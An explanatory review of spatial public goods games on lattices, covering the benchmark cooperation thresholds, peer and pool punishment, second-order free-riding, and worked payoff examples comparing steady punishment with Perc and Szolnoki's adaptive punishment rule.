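# Adaptive and Steady Punishment in Spatial Public Goods Games

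## The spatial public goods game and the cost of punishing

The public goods game is evolutionary game theory's standard model of a conflict between private and common interest. Each member of a group may contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied by some factor and then shared equally among all members, so those who contribute nothing end up with more than those who contribute. If individuals tend to copy whoever is doing well, contributions disappear, and the group ends up worse off than if everyone had contributed. This outcome is usually called the tragedy of the commons.

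Punishment is one possible remedy, in which some contributors spend a little extra to fine those who do not contribute. Most models include these punishers from the start and give them a fine that never changes. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, dropped both assumptions. Their simulations, in which individuals interact only with neighbours, bear on whether punishment can appear among contributors when nobody starts as a punisher, and whether adjustable punishment does better than fixed punishment. Under their rule, adaptive punishment, contributors raise their fines after non-contributors spread nearby and lower them otherwise. They compared it with steady punishment, in which punishers contribute and always fine every non-contributor in their groups the same amount.

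### One group of five

In a public goods game, cooperators contribute to a common fund and defectors do not. The contributions are multiplied by the synergy factor, r, and shared equally among all players in the group. Suppose four players in a group of five each contribute 1. With r = 3, the fund of 4 becomes 12 and each player receives 2.4. A cooperator nets 1.4 after subtracting the contribution, while the defector keeps all 2.4.

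Had the defector contributed too, the fund of 5 would have become 15 and each share 3, which leaves 2 after the contribution. Defecting therefore earned 0.4 more. A contribution of 1 returns only r/5 to the player who makes it, so when r is below 5, defecting earns 1 − r/5 more whatever the other four do. Yet with r = 3, each player nets 2 if all five contribute and nothing if all five defect.

In a well-mixed population, where anyone may meet anyone, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of players on average, so this private gain decides the outcome. The review *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) places the threshold at a synergy factor equal to the group size. Everyone ends up defecting below that threshold and cooperating above it.

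### The game on a lattice

In the spatial public goods game, each player occupies a fixed site on a square lattice whose opposite edges are joined, so every player has four nearest neighbours. Each player forms a group of five with these neighbours and also belongs to the four groups centred on them. It plays the same strategy in all five groups, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from each. In the basic game, a random half of the players start as cooperators and the rest as defectors.

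Strategies then spread by imitation. The simulation picks a player x at random, picks one of its neighbours y, and computes the payoffs P_x and P_y. Player y copies the strategy of x with probability

q = 1 / (1 + exp[(P_y − P_x)/K]).

K sets the amount of noise. When it is close to zero, y copies x only if x earns more; when it is very large, y copies x about half the time, whatever their payoffs. Perc and Szolnoki used K = 0.5, the usual choice in this literature. At that value, y copies a neighbour who earns 1 more with probability about 0.88, and one who earns 1 less with probability about 0.12. One Monte Carlo step is a full round of such updates, in which each player has on average one chance to be copied or to copy. Imitation can only spread strategies that some player already has, so a strategy that dies out cannot return.

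Spatial reciprocity is the protection cooperators get from clustering, because they then mostly share with one another. The table shows how much this protection depends on the shape of the cluster. It gives payoffs at r = 3, summed over five groups, for a cooperator and a defector who are next to each other.

| Arrangement | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| One cooperator in an area of defectors | −2 | 1.2 |
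| Straight border between the two areas | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| The same border after one cooperator on it has turned defector (the new defector and the cooperator beside it on the border) | 4.6 | 7.8 |
| One defector in an area of cooperators | 8.8 | 12 |

Cooperators have the advantage along a straight border. A defector there copies the cooperator opposite with probability 0.96, while a cooperator copies the defector opposite with a probability of only about 0.04. But when a cooperator does switch, the new defector sits in a dent in the cooperators' line, where most of its groups contain three or four cooperators. Its payoff is then 3.2 higher than that of the cooperators on either side. Either of them will almost certainly copy the defector if the simulation selects it to compare payoffs. This fits Perc and Szolnoki's general observation that a smooth interface (the border between areas held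 by different strategies) helps cooperators, while a rough one allows defectors to invade even at fairly high synergy factors.

The combined outcome of these local contests can only be found by simulation. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, simulated the game without punishment on several kinds of lattice. Later studies use two of their thresholds as benchmarks. On the square lattice, with groups of five and K = 0.5, cooperators survive when r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors when r is above 5.49. Between these values the two coexist, and the cooperators' share rises from 0 to 1 as r increases.

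The lower benchmark, r = 3.74, shows how much clustering helps cooperators, since they would need r above 5 to survive in a well-mixed population. It is also the natural test for a punishment rule, because clustering alone cannot keep cooperators alive below it. The upper benchmark shows that space also protects defectors when they are thinly scattered. At r = 5, where selection in a well-mixed population would begin to favour cooperators, a lone defector among cooperators still earns 20, while its neighbours earn 18.

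Both figures come from simulations and hold for one set-up. The exact transition points are unknown, as Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) point out in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*. Their approximate equations describe a simpler version of the game, in which players sit on a random network with four neighbours each and collect a payoff from only one group. In that version, cooperators survive above r = 2.5 without noise, and the threshold climbs towards 5 as noise grows. Szolnoki and colleagues had also found that less noise lets groups of five on the square lattice sustain cooperators at lower synergy factors. When payoffs barely affect who copies whom, the advantage of space disappears. *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) derives the same condition for that limit as for a well-mixed population, that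 r must exceed the group size. So spatial reciprocity in this game needs imitation that responds fairly strongly to payoffs, which K = 0.5 provides.

### Why punishers lose when anyone may meet anyone

The game can be extended so that some cooperators fine defectors. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, analysed this in a well-mixed population before turning to a different sanction, excluding defectors from the shared benefit. One of their examples uses the same group as above, five players with r = 3. Each punisher contributes, fines every defector in its group 0.5, and pays 0.03 per fine. The cost ratio α, the punisher's cost per unit of fine, is therefore 0.06, so punishing is very cheap.

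Let p be the share of punishers in the population, d the share of defectors, and B the average benefit a player draws from the contributions of the four others. The average payoffs are

- cooperator: B − 0.4
- defector: B − 2p
- punisher: B − 0.4 − 0.12d

The 0.4 is the net cost of contributing, 1 − r/5. The term 2p comes from the fine of 0.5 that each punisher among the four co-players imposes, and 0.12d comes from the cost of 0.03 for punishing each defector among them.

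When almost everyone defects, B and p are close to zero, so defectors earn about 0 and a rare punisher earns −0.52. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers do better than defectors only once they make up about a quarter of it (p above 0.245). Selection alone would not raise rare punishers to that share.

If the defectors disappear, d = 0 and punishers and cooperators earn the same, so selection favors neither. A population of contributors resists new defectors as long as 2p > 0.4, meaning more than a fifth of its members punish. But each time a few defectors arrive, by mutation or migration, the punishers bear the cost of driving them out and the other cooperators do not, so the ratio of punishers to cooperators falls a little. Eventually it drops below the level that deters defection, and the next defectors take over. Lowering the cost of fining delays this by reducing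 the punishers' disadvantage, but the ratio still falls at any positive cost.

Cooperators who benefit from others' punishment of defectors without sharing its cost are second-order free-riders. They displace the punishers they depend on to survive, and Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, describe them as crowding out their friends. Harsher fines do not solve the problem in a well-mixed population. Wang and colleagues show that some starting mixtures still end in universal defection however large the fine, because a few punishers can reach only a few of the defectors. With fixed neighbours, a sufficiently large fine prevents this outcome in their analysis, and in simulations steady punishers on a lattice can escape the free-riders by settling apart from them.

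### Peer and pool punishment, and the option of staying out

The punishment discussed so far is peer punishment, in which individual players fine the defectors they meet and pay only when there is someone to fine. Pool punishment works through an institution. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) gives the examples of a police system or a sheriff, a paid third party that does the punishing. In the lattice model of *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011), each pool-punisher pays a fixed sum into a punishment fund in every group and every round, even when there are no defectors. A defector pays the fine if its group contains at least one pool-punisher, and additional pool-punishers don't increase it.

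The difference in timing affects the second-order free-rider problem. Peer punishers stop paying when defectors are gone, so they then earn the same as cooperators. Pool-punishers keep paying, so cooperators always earn more than they do, even in a population where everybody contributes. On a lattice this can produce cyclic dominance, in which cooperators invade pool-punishers, defectors invade cooperators, and pool-punishers invade defectors, so all three strategies survive. Steady and adaptive punishment are both forms of peer punishment, but under adaptive punishment the amount a peer spends varies.

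In this literature, "voluntary" can describe punishment, when players may contribute without fining anybody, or participation, when players may leave the game as "loners" and take a small but certain payoff instead. Voluntary punishment creates second-order free-riders, who contribute but do not punish. In the well-mixed model of *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues, 2014), pool punishment can evolve only if individuals are free to stay out or if investments in punishment also act as a signal to other players. According to Perc and colleagues, however, optional participation alone leaves a population of cooperators, defectors and loners cycling among the three strategies and doing no better on average than if everybody had abstained. Perc and Szolnoki's comparison of adaptive and steady punishment has no loners. Every player takes part in all five groups in every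 round, so the freedom to leave cannot explain any punishment that arises there.

### Reading a phase diagram

Studies in this field usually present their results as phase diagrams, which show which strategies survive in the long run at each combination of parameters. Lines separate regions with different survivors, and labels name the survivors in each region, such as D for defectors alone or C + D for cooperators and defectors together. A typical diagram fixes the synergy factor and plots the fine against the cost of imposing it. On the lattice, each punisher usually imposes a quarter of the stated fine on each defector in a group and bears a quarter of the stated cost for it, so a defector pays the full fine in a group only when the other four members are all punishers. Perc and Szolnoki instead plotted the synergy factor against the size of the step by which cooperators raise their fines,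 with a separate diagram for each cost ratio.

Helbing and colleagues' diagram for r = 3.8 shows what happens as the fine grows from zero while the cost stays at 0.1. At first cooperators and defectors coexist, as they would without punishment, because r is just above the threshold of 3.74. At a certain fine, steady punishers abruptly replace the cooperators and coexist with the defectors. The defectors' share then shrinks as the fine rises, reaching zero at a fine of about 0.326, beyond which only steady punishers remain.

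The disappearance of the defectors is a continuous transition, with their share falling smoothly to zero as the fine approaches the line. Close to the line, the share is proportional to the remaining distance raised to the power 0.584, so halving the distance cuts the share by about a third. The same exponent appears in simple models of how spreading processes such as infections die out. The replacement of cooperators by steady punishers is a discontinuous transition, in which the make-up of the population changes abruptly. On either side of such a line, both outcomes can be stable if left alone, and a small change in a parameter determines which one displaces the other. A phase diagram doesn't show how fast the population changes, and it gives little information about the share of each strategy. In a region marked C + D, for example, cooperators may make up 1% or 99% of the population.

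### Small lattices and short runs

On a small simulated lattice, chance can wipe out a strategy that would survive on a larger one. Imitation never brings a lost strategy back, so the run then settles into a wrong outcome that looks stable. Szolnoki and colleagues give the clearest demonstration, using pool punishment at r = 2 with a fine of 0.79 and a cost of 0.1. On a 390 by 390 lattice with a random start, pool-punishers took over completely within 1,000 Monte Carlo steps. When the same lattice started with solid blocks of each strategy, at the same parameters, it settled into cyclic dominance with all three strategies present. When they placed the two outcomes side by side and let them compete, the three-strategy state won. A random start leads to that state reliably only when the lattice has more than 1,500 players along each side.

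Alliances of strategies need time and room to form. A random start gives each strategy the same number of players, but if a combination takes long to organise, one of its strategies may die out before it forms. On a very large lattice every combination forms somewhere, and the strongest can then spread. It is more reliable to let the candidate combinations develop separately and then compete. For a related game with loners, Perc and colleagues show a lattice split into two halves by a closed border. Each half developed its own mixture of strategies for 20,000 steps before the border opened. One mixture won at r = 2.80 and the other at r = 2.81, although both were stable on their own at either value.

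Runs that stop too early also mislead. From a random start, defectors usually spread at first because cooperators have not yet formed clusters, and the surviving clusters grow back only later. Hauert (2007) notes this early lead for defectors in the online tutorial *Reward & Punishment*, and adds that on small lattices near the threshold, chance decides which side wins. Discontinuous transitions are the hardest to locate. In *Effectiveness of conditional punishment for the evolution of public cooperation* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013), steady punishers near one such transition died out by chance on lattices that were too small, which would have put the wrong survivors on the phase diagram. Where they did win, they often needed more than a million steps on a 1,600 by 1,600 lattice. To compare adaptive with steady punishment, Perc and Szolnoki used lattices from 200 to 7,000 players along a side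 and ran some simulations for ten million steps.

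## Steady punishment: a fixed strategy of fining every defector

Steady punishers lose to second-order free-riders in a well-mixed population, but on a lattice they can win. *Punishment and reputation in spatial public goods games* (Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund, 2003) presents one of the earliest simulations of this contest. Players interact in groups of three, and each either contributes or not and either punishes defectors or not, which gives four strategies. According to Hauert's tutorial, punishment lowers the synergy factor at which cooperators can survive, and cooperators and defectors no longer coexist. Depending on how many players start with each strategy and where they stand, either everyone ends up defecting, or the defectors vanish and leave a frozen pattern of punishers and plain cooperators, who contribute without punishing. At higher synergy factors the pattern contains fewer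 punishers, because plain cooperators can then displace defectors without punishers' help.

In 2005 Nakamaru and Iwasa compared two rules for evolution on a lattice, one in which a player's score affects its chance of surviving and one in which it affects how many offspring the player has. Under the survival rule, a player can benefit from lowering a neighbour's score, as punishment does, even if this also lowers its own. In a sequel with four strategies, Nakamaru reports that, on a lattice, defectors who punish other defectors help contributing punishers to spread under both rules, while plain cooperators hinder them.

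In 2010 Dirk Helbing, Attila Szolnoki, Matjaž Perc and György Szabó published several studies that covered many more combinations of fine, cost and synergy factor and used much longer simulations. The length mattered because punishers who looked beaten early often won in the end.

### Payoffs and starting positions

*Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), by Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, models competition among four strategies: cooperators, defectors, steady punishers and punishing defectors, who contribute nothing but fine other defectors. *Punish, but not too hard*, by the same four researchers, includes three strategies at a time, which separates the effects of the two kinds of punisher. Both models use the lattice, groups of five and imitation rule described above.

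Let f be the stated fine and c the stated cost, of which each steady punisher imposes and pays a quarter per defector in a group. If the other four members of a group include N_C cooperators, N_D defectors and N_P steady punishers, the payoffs from that group are

- cooperator: r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1
- defector: r(N_C + N_P)/5 − f·N_P/4
- steady punisher: r(N_C + N_P + 1)/5 − 1 − c·N_D/4

The cost ratio α is c/f. Defectors who punish receive a defector's payoff minus c/4 for each defector they punish. Each punisher contributes the same amount to the fine regardless of how many others punish. Later models of conditional punishment drop this assumption.

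A player's total payoff comes from five groups, so its position on the lattice determines how much punishment it gives or receives. The table gives the total fines and costs for a neighboring punisher and defector in the same four arrangements as the earlier table.

| Arrangement | Punisher's cost | Defector's fine |
|---|---|---|
| One punisher in an area of defectors | 5c | 0.5f |
| Straight border between the two areas | 1.75c | 1.75f |
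| The same border after one punisher on it has turned defector (the new defector and the punisher beside it on the border) | 2.25c | 3.25f |
| One defector in an area of punishers | 0.5c | 5f |

A lone punisher bears the cost of up to twenty acts of punishment but barely reduces any one neighbour's payoff. A lone defector surrounded by punishers is fined by all of them, and they share the cost. Punishment therefore helps whichever side is in the local majority, so steady punishers need to form clusters before they benefit from punishing.

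All of these simulations start with punishers already on the lattice, so they can explain how punishment spreads but not where it comes from. Each strategy occupies a random quarter of the sites in the four-strategy model and a random third in the three-strategy model. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) still describes runs that begin with two punishing strategies, each on a quarter of the sites. Helbing and colleagues suggested letting levels of punishment evolve alongside strategies. They expected that costly punishment would bring no advantage at first, and would spread only after enough successful punishers happened to end up in the same neighbourhood.

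### Winning without meeting the free-riders

In one run of the four-strategy model on a 100 by 100 lattice, steady punishers overcome second-order free-riders. The synergy factor is 4.4, so cooperators could survive without punishment but could not eliminate defectors. The fine and the cost of punishing are both 0.1.

- After 10 Monte Carlo steps, defectors dominate, as they usually do early on from a random start.
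- After 100 steps, plain cooperators are the most common strategy, as the surviving clusters of contributors earn high payoffs and grow. The punishing defectors have almost disappeared.
- After 500 steps, cooperators and steady punishers occupy separate areas with defectors in between.
- After 1,000 steps, each of the two is still fighting the defectors along its own borders.
- After 2,000 steps, the cooperators are gone. Steady punishers hold most of the lattice, with a small fraction of defectors among them.

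Punishers displace cooperators mainly through indirect territorial competition, in which defectors take ground from cooperators and punishers take ground from defectors. Cooperators' advantage as second-order free-riders matters only where they share groups with punishers, and the strip of defectors between them largely prevents that.

Punishers have only a small advantage over cooperators. With f = c = 0.1, the payoffs in the table imply that fines and costs cancel along a straight border, so punishers do exactly as well against defectors there as cooperators do. They do better only where the border is uneven. A defector who has just broken into the line earns 2.36 more than the cooperator beside it, but 2.26 more than a punisher in the same place. Over thousands of steps along many uneven borders, that difference is probably enough to decide the contest. If the cost rises to 0.3 while the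 fine stays at 0.1, punishers do worse than cooperators by 0.35 at both straight and uneven borders. In the simulation with those values, cooperators and defectors coexist and the punishers die out.

Cooperators and punishers separate early, while their clusters are still small. Helbing and colleagues tracked this in their three-strategy model with r = 3.8, a fine of 0.3 and a cost of 0.2. After 10 steps, cooperators and punishers shared the few islands that had survived the defectors' initial surge. Inside an island, away from defectors, nobody pays fines or costs, so both strategies earn the same and players copy each other at random. On an island of a few players, random copying soon leaves only one strategy. By step 40 most islands consisted of a single strategy, and by step 150 punishers had largely replaced cooperators. At step 1,000 only defectors and punishers remained.

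The result doesn't depend much on the square lattice or on groups of five. Helbing and colleagues reported that steady punishers also displaced plain cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25, and on small-world and random networks in which everyone still had four neighbours. They expected very large groups to reach the well-mixed outcome, in which everybody defects.

### After the defectors are gone

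At higher fines, steady punishers often eliminate the defectors while some cooperators remain. Cooperators and punishers then earn the same, so a player copies a neighbour of either type with probability one half.

Physicists call this the voter model, after voters who adopt the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. The borders between areas wander at random, with nothing to straighten or push them, and the patches grow only logarithmically with time. On a 400 by 400 lattice, one strategy could need up to ten million steps to take over. In a shorter run the two strategies seem to coexist permanently, and Wang and colleagues label this region as coexistence on their phase diagrams. The frozen patterns in the model of Brandt and colleagues also consist of strategies with equal payoffs. Such patterns drift if players sometimes copy neighbours who earn no more than they do, as happens under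 the rule with K = 0.5, and freeze if they never do.

Helbing and colleagues argue that punishers eventually win this contest because they are in the majority by the time the defectors die out. A majority makes that outcome likely but doesn't guarantee it. When copying is neutral, a strategy's expected share stays constant, so its chance of taking over the whole lattice equals its share when the neutral phase begins. For example, punishers who make up 90% of the players at that point have a 90% chance of winning.

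Rare mutations make the steady punishers' victory faster and more certain. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) studies a model in which each player has a small probability of switching to a random strategy, regardless of its neighbours. The simulations started with 60% steady punishers and 40% cooperators on a 1,600 by 1,600 lattice. Without mutation, the shares had hardly moved after 10,000 steps. With a mutation rate of one in a million, or two or three mutants per step on the whole lattice, punishers took over quickly.

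The important mutants are defectors. A defector that appears among cooperators can multiply, because the synergy factor is too low for cooperators to survive against defectors on their own, but one that appears among punishers usually cannot. Defectors therefore spread into the cooperators' areas, and punishers then replace them there. The defectors' share rises briefly just before the punishers take over, then falls back to almost nothing.

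On the lattice, arriving defectors harm mainly the cooperators, because defectors near a cluster of cooperators meet hardly any punishers. In a well-mixed population, the same small inflow of defectors gradually weakens the punishers instead.

But mutations have to be rare for punishers to dominate. With a fine and cost of 0.6 each, punishers stayed dominant up to a mutation rate of about one in a thousand. At about one in a hundred or more, defectors spread to nearly the whole lattice, because random switching breaks up the clusters and mixes the strategies almost as thoroughly as if any player could meet any other.

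Reputation could also break the tie. Brandt and colleagues let players sometimes learn whether the others in their group punish. Contributors of both types then occasionally defect when they know that nobody will fine them. This hurts groups of plain cooperators, who cannot punish, and punishers take over for most synergy factors. Without some such pressure, selection no longer acts on the willingness to punish. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010) reports the same for a well-mixed population in which genes set each player's probability of punishing. Where punishment was effective and cost the punisher little, defectors practically vanished and the punishment gene began to drift.

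### How large the fine must be

In Helbing and colleagues' phase diagram for r = 3.8, punishers replace cooperators abruptly at every cost, including the 0.1 described earlier. This would be expected from indirect competition, because punishers gradually take all the cooperators' ground if they resist defectors even slightly better than cooperators do, and lose all their own if they resist less well.

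A sufficiently large fine leaves only punishers, whatever the cost of punishing. Below a critical cost of about 0.65, punishers share the lattice with defectors until the fine is large enough to eliminate the defectors. Above that cost, any fine that lets punishers replace cooperators also eliminates the defectors, so the population jumps straight to punishers alone.

The range of costs that allows coexistence shrinks as the synergy factor falls. At r = 3.5 the critical cost is about 0.51, according to the companion study on mutations. Without punishment, only defectors survive at this synergy factor, because it is below the cooperators' survival threshold of 3.74. When the synergy factor is low enough, coexistence disappears and the population ends up as either all defectors or all punishers.

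Wang and colleagues derived a formula for the fine beyond which defectors cannot persist from any starting mixture, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. It holds in the limit where payoffs barely affect who copies whom. For four neighbours, and with the fine and cost scaled as in the lattice models, it becomes

f* = (20/3)(1 − r/5) + (17/3)c.

The first term compensates for the private gain from defecting, and the second for the cost of punishing. At r = 3.8 and c = 0.1 the formula gives about 2.17, more than six times the fine of about 0.326 at which defectors disappeared in the simulation. The gap fits the earlier result that clustering gives cooperators no advantage in this game when imitation hardly responds to payoffs. Fines alone must then offset the gain from defecting, whereas at K = 0.5 spatial reciprocity offsets much of it.

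Wang and colleagues also found that mild fines work worse on a network, where neighbours are fixed, than in a well-mixed population, because punishers on a network need a higher fine before they can win from any starting point at all.

For intermediate fines, the simulated phase diagrams contain a region where chance determines the winner. Cooperators die out there, and the lattice ends up with only defectors or only punishers. Punishers win if a small colony of them happens to survive the early surge of defectors, since it can then grow. This is more likely in larger populations, which have more places where a colony could survive.

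### Defectors who punish

Punishing defectors bear the cost of punishing and are also fined, and they usually disappear quickly when steady punishers are present. The four-strategy model has one small exception, where the cost of punishing is very low. At r = 3.5, with a fine of 0.12 and a cost of 0.005, ordinary defectors eliminated the plain cooperators within about 250 steps and seemed to be winning. Steady punishers and punishing defectors then together pushed them back. The punishing defectors benefited from the steady punishers' contributions and helped fine the ordinary defectors. After 12,000 steps the ordinary defectors had vanished and the two punishing strategies coexisted. This coexistence ends at higher costs or higher fines.

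Without steady punishers, the punishing defectors' allies are plain cooperators. Helbing and colleagues found that this alliance can work at r = 3.8 if the cost is below about 0.095. The ratio of the two strategies stays nearly constant as they expand into the defectors' territory. Defectors would invade unprotected cooperators who moved ahead alone, while punishing defectors who did so would have nobody to exploit.

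Increasing the fine helps this alliance only up to a point. Punishing defectors fine one another as well as ordinary defectors, so a heavier fine also reduces their own numbers. With a cost of 0.01, cooperators and punishing defectors occupy the lattice together up to a fine of about 2.17. Beyond that, ordinary defectors return, because too few punishing defectors remain to contain them. At about 3.88 the punishing defectors die out, leaving the same mixture of cooperators and defectors as without punishment. The warning in the title *Punish, but not too hard* applies to punishing defectors. Steady punishers, by contrast, don't fine each other, and in their version of the model larger fines never reduce overall cooperation, though they can't increase it once the defectors are gone.

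*Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) studies antisocial punishment, in which defectors fine cooperators. When punishment is relatively expensive, defectors who do not punish have an advantage over those who do. They form a layer around the punishing cooperators that shields them from the antisocial punishers. Second-order free-riding on antisocial punishment can therefore indirectly help cooperation.

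### How a cycle can keep defectors alive

Steady punishers do not always escape second-order free-riders. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) describes how, in some conditions, peer punishment produces the same rock-paper-scissors cycle as pool punishment. Perc and Szolnoki ran an example of this cycle to compare with adaptive punishment, using a synergy factor of 1.7, a fine of 5 and a cost of 2.5.

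The payoffs along a straight border show how the cycle works. A punisher facing defectors there earns about −3.3 and the defector opposite about −6.4, so the defector is likely to copy the punisher. If one player in the punishers' front line is instead a plain cooperator, it earns 1.1 because it does not fine defectors. The punishers next to it still earn −3.3 and are very likely to copy it. The defector opposite still receives most of the fines and earns −3.9, so for now the cooperator is unlikely to copy it.

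As more of the line switches, however, fewer punishers are left to impose fines. Once a border has only cooperators on one side, the defectors on the other earn 2.4 against the cooperators' 1.1 and advance until they meet punishers again.

The high cost of punishing explains much of the difference from the run at r = 4.4. A cooperator bordering defectors saved 4.4 by not punishing here, compared with less than 0.2 in the earlier run. Plain cooperators could therefore quickly replace punishers wherever the two shared a border with defectors.

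This cycle is less robust than the pool-punishment cycle, because cooperators outperform peer punishers only while defectors are nearby. In Wang and colleagues' equations, a large enough pool-punishment fine produces a cycle, but a large enough peer-punishment fine eliminates the defectors. Cycles among peer punishers may therefore depend on strong imitation and the spatial patterns it creates.

Cyclic dominance can help cooperation. *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (2023) describes rotating spirals of defectors, cooperators and punishers on a lattice, in which cooperators survive at synergy factors otherwise far too low for them. Perc and Szolnoki argue, however, that in models with punishment, defectors usually benefit most from cyclic dominance. In their example, punishers could drive out defectors if they faced them alone. But cooperators who do not punish,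 known as second-order free-riders, take over areas from punishers, and defectors survive by spreading into those areas.

Whether a simulation shows such a cycle depends on its size. In a small well-mixed population playing rock-paper-scissors, random fluctuations eliminate two of the three strategies after a time roughly proportional to the number of players. A large lattice avoids this because different areas are at different stages of the cycle, which keeps the overall shares steady. Adding enough long-distance links can synchronise the areas, and the swings may then grow until one strategy dies out. In the example with r = 1.7, Perc and Szolnoki needed a lattice of 7,000 by 7,000 players to confirm the cycle from a random start. They could show it on a 240 by 240 lattice only by arranging the three strategies in layers beforehand.

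## Adaptive punishment: fines that start when defectors spread

Steady punishers fine defectors at the same rate whether or not defectors are spreading. Perc and Szolnoki based their alternative on two everyday observations. The first is that a rise in antisocial behaviour makes the people it threatens more willing to punish, and to punish more severely. The second is that even willing punishers try to avoid the cost once punishment is no longer needed. Perc and Szolnoki's extreme example is governments tightening security after a terrorist attack. In the model, each cooperator carries a counter that rises when defectors gain ground nearby and otherwise falls.

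### The rule, update by update

As in the basic game, the lattice starts with only cooperators and defectors. Each player has a whole-number counter called punishing activity, π, which starts at zero, so nobody punishes at first. Player y still copies its neighbour x with probability q, but the effect on π depends on the two players.

- If a cooperator copies a defector, it becomes a defector and its π returns to zero. Every remaining cooperator in the five groups that contain the lost player raises its own π by one.
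- If a defector copies a cooperator, it becomes a cooperator with π = 0, and nobody else's π changes.
- If both are cooperators, y adopts x's value of π with probability q, whether that value is higher or lower than its own.
- If both are defectors, nothing happens.

If defectors fail to spread, every cooperator whose counter π is above zero lowers it by one every second round, where a round is one Monte Carlo step.

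π rises only when a cooperator copies a defector's strategy. A cooperator with defectors on all four sides therefore never fines them if no cooperator in its groups has copied a defector. π also stays the same when a cooperator compares payoffs with a neighbouring defector and does not copy it.

Because groups overlap, a cooperator responds to takeovers at any of the 12 sites within two steps of its own. If its π falls by one every two rounds regardless, π rises on average whenever there is more than one takeover every two rounds across those 12 sites. This threshold is low, at one takeover per site every 24 rounds. Defectors usually surge early in a run from a random start, so fines probably build up quickly in the first few rounds.

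### Payoffs

Let N_C and N_D be the numbers of cooperators and defectors in a group, this time counting the player itself. The fine step Δ is the amount by which one unit of π raises the fine, and α is the cost ratio. A player's payoff from one group is

- cooperator: rN_C/5 − 1 − N_D·π·αΔ/4
- defector: rN_C/5 − (Δ/4)·(sum of π over the cooperators in the group)

Each cooperator takes πΔ/4 from every defector in the group and pays πΔα/4 to do so. In this notation, a steady punisher is a cooperator whose π always stays at 1, so its stated fine is Δ and its stated cost is αΔ. Perc and Szolnoki call punishment costly only when α is above 1, so that punishers lose more than they take from defectors.

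A cooperator with π = 0 pays nothing to punish defectors, so it is a second-order free-rider whenever others nearby have a positive π. Cooperators can copy each other's π, so free-riding can spread by imitation, as it does under steady punishment. Under adaptive punishment, however, a free-rider starts punishing after the next takeover within two steps, which raises its π along with that of the other cooperators in range.

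### One takeover on a straight border

Perc and Szolnoki used r = 2.8, Δ = 7.4 and α = 1 in one of their simulations. With these values, a cooperator with π = 1 fines each defector 7.4/4 = 1.85 in every group they share, and pays 1.85 for each fine.

When a cooperator copies a neighbouring defector, the five groups it belongs to cover 13 sites: its own, its four neighbours' and the eight that lie two steps away. At least one of the other 12 sites holds the defector it copied, so at most 11 cooperators can react. All 11 react if that defector was alone among cooperators. On a straight border, four of the 12 are defectors, so eight cooperators react.

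How much each of those eight fines the new defector depends on how many groups the two share. Players who are adjacent or touch diagonally share two groups, while players two steps apart in a straight line share only one. A reacting cooperator next to the new defector therefore takes 3.70 from it in total, and one two steps away in a straight line takes 1.85. The table gives the total payoffs over all five groups just after the takeover, assuming that every π was zero beforehand.

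| Player | Payoff without punishment | Fines or costs | Payoff with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New defector | 7.28 | 13 × 1.85 = 24.05 | −16.77 |
| Cooperator beside it on the border | 3.96 | 9 × 1.85 = 16.65 | −12.69 |
| Cooperator directly behind it | 7.32 | 3 × 1.85 = 5.55 | 1.77 |
| Older defector facing the cooperator beside it | 2.80 | 5 × 1.85 = 9.25 | −6.45 |

Without punishment, the cooperators on either side of the new defector would copy it with probability 0.999 if the simulation selected them to compare payoffs with it. The fines reduce that probability to about 0.0003 and make the new defector almost certain to copy any of its three cooperating neighbours when it compares payoffs with them. Each player gets a chance to copy a neighbour about once per round on average, and three of the new defector's four neighbours are cooperators. So if nothing else changes, the border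 closes again after an average of about 1.3 rounds.

The reaction also lowers the payoffs of the cooperators beside the gap, because many of their group members are defectors and they fine all of them, including those that have not gained any ground. Each of these cooperators now earns 6.24 less than the older defector facing it, which receives only five fines because cooperators farther along the border have not reacted. Before the takeover, the cooperator would have earned 1.16 more than that defector. If the simulation selects this pair while the fines last, a second cooperator will very probably become a defector.

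If the gap widens, the fines increase. Four cooperators have then seen both takeovers and have π = 2, so the fines are 3.70 per group. The two new defectors each lose 33.3 to fines and earn about −27.1. The cooperators at the two ends of the widened gap earn even less, −33.6, but those directly behind them earn −12.3. The gap can now close only from behind, where cooperators share few groups with defectors and so lose little by punishing.

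### How the fines fade

A cooperator that has seen three takeovers in quick succession fines each defector 5.55 per group, and the fine then falls by 1.85 every two rounds until it reaches zero. A single unit of π lasts at most two rounds, and less if the takeover comes late in the two-round cycle. Since an average repair takes 1.3 rounds, some gaps will still be open when the fines stop. Payoffs then return to their levels without punishment, and the new defector again earns about 3.3 more than the cooperators beside it. Another takeover becomes likely, and it starts the fines again.

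When a player returns to cooperating and closes a gap in the border, its π is 0 at first, so it pays nothing for punishment, while its neighbours still fine the defector opposite. The returning player earns 5.08 and the defector earns −5.33, so the border may even advance there.

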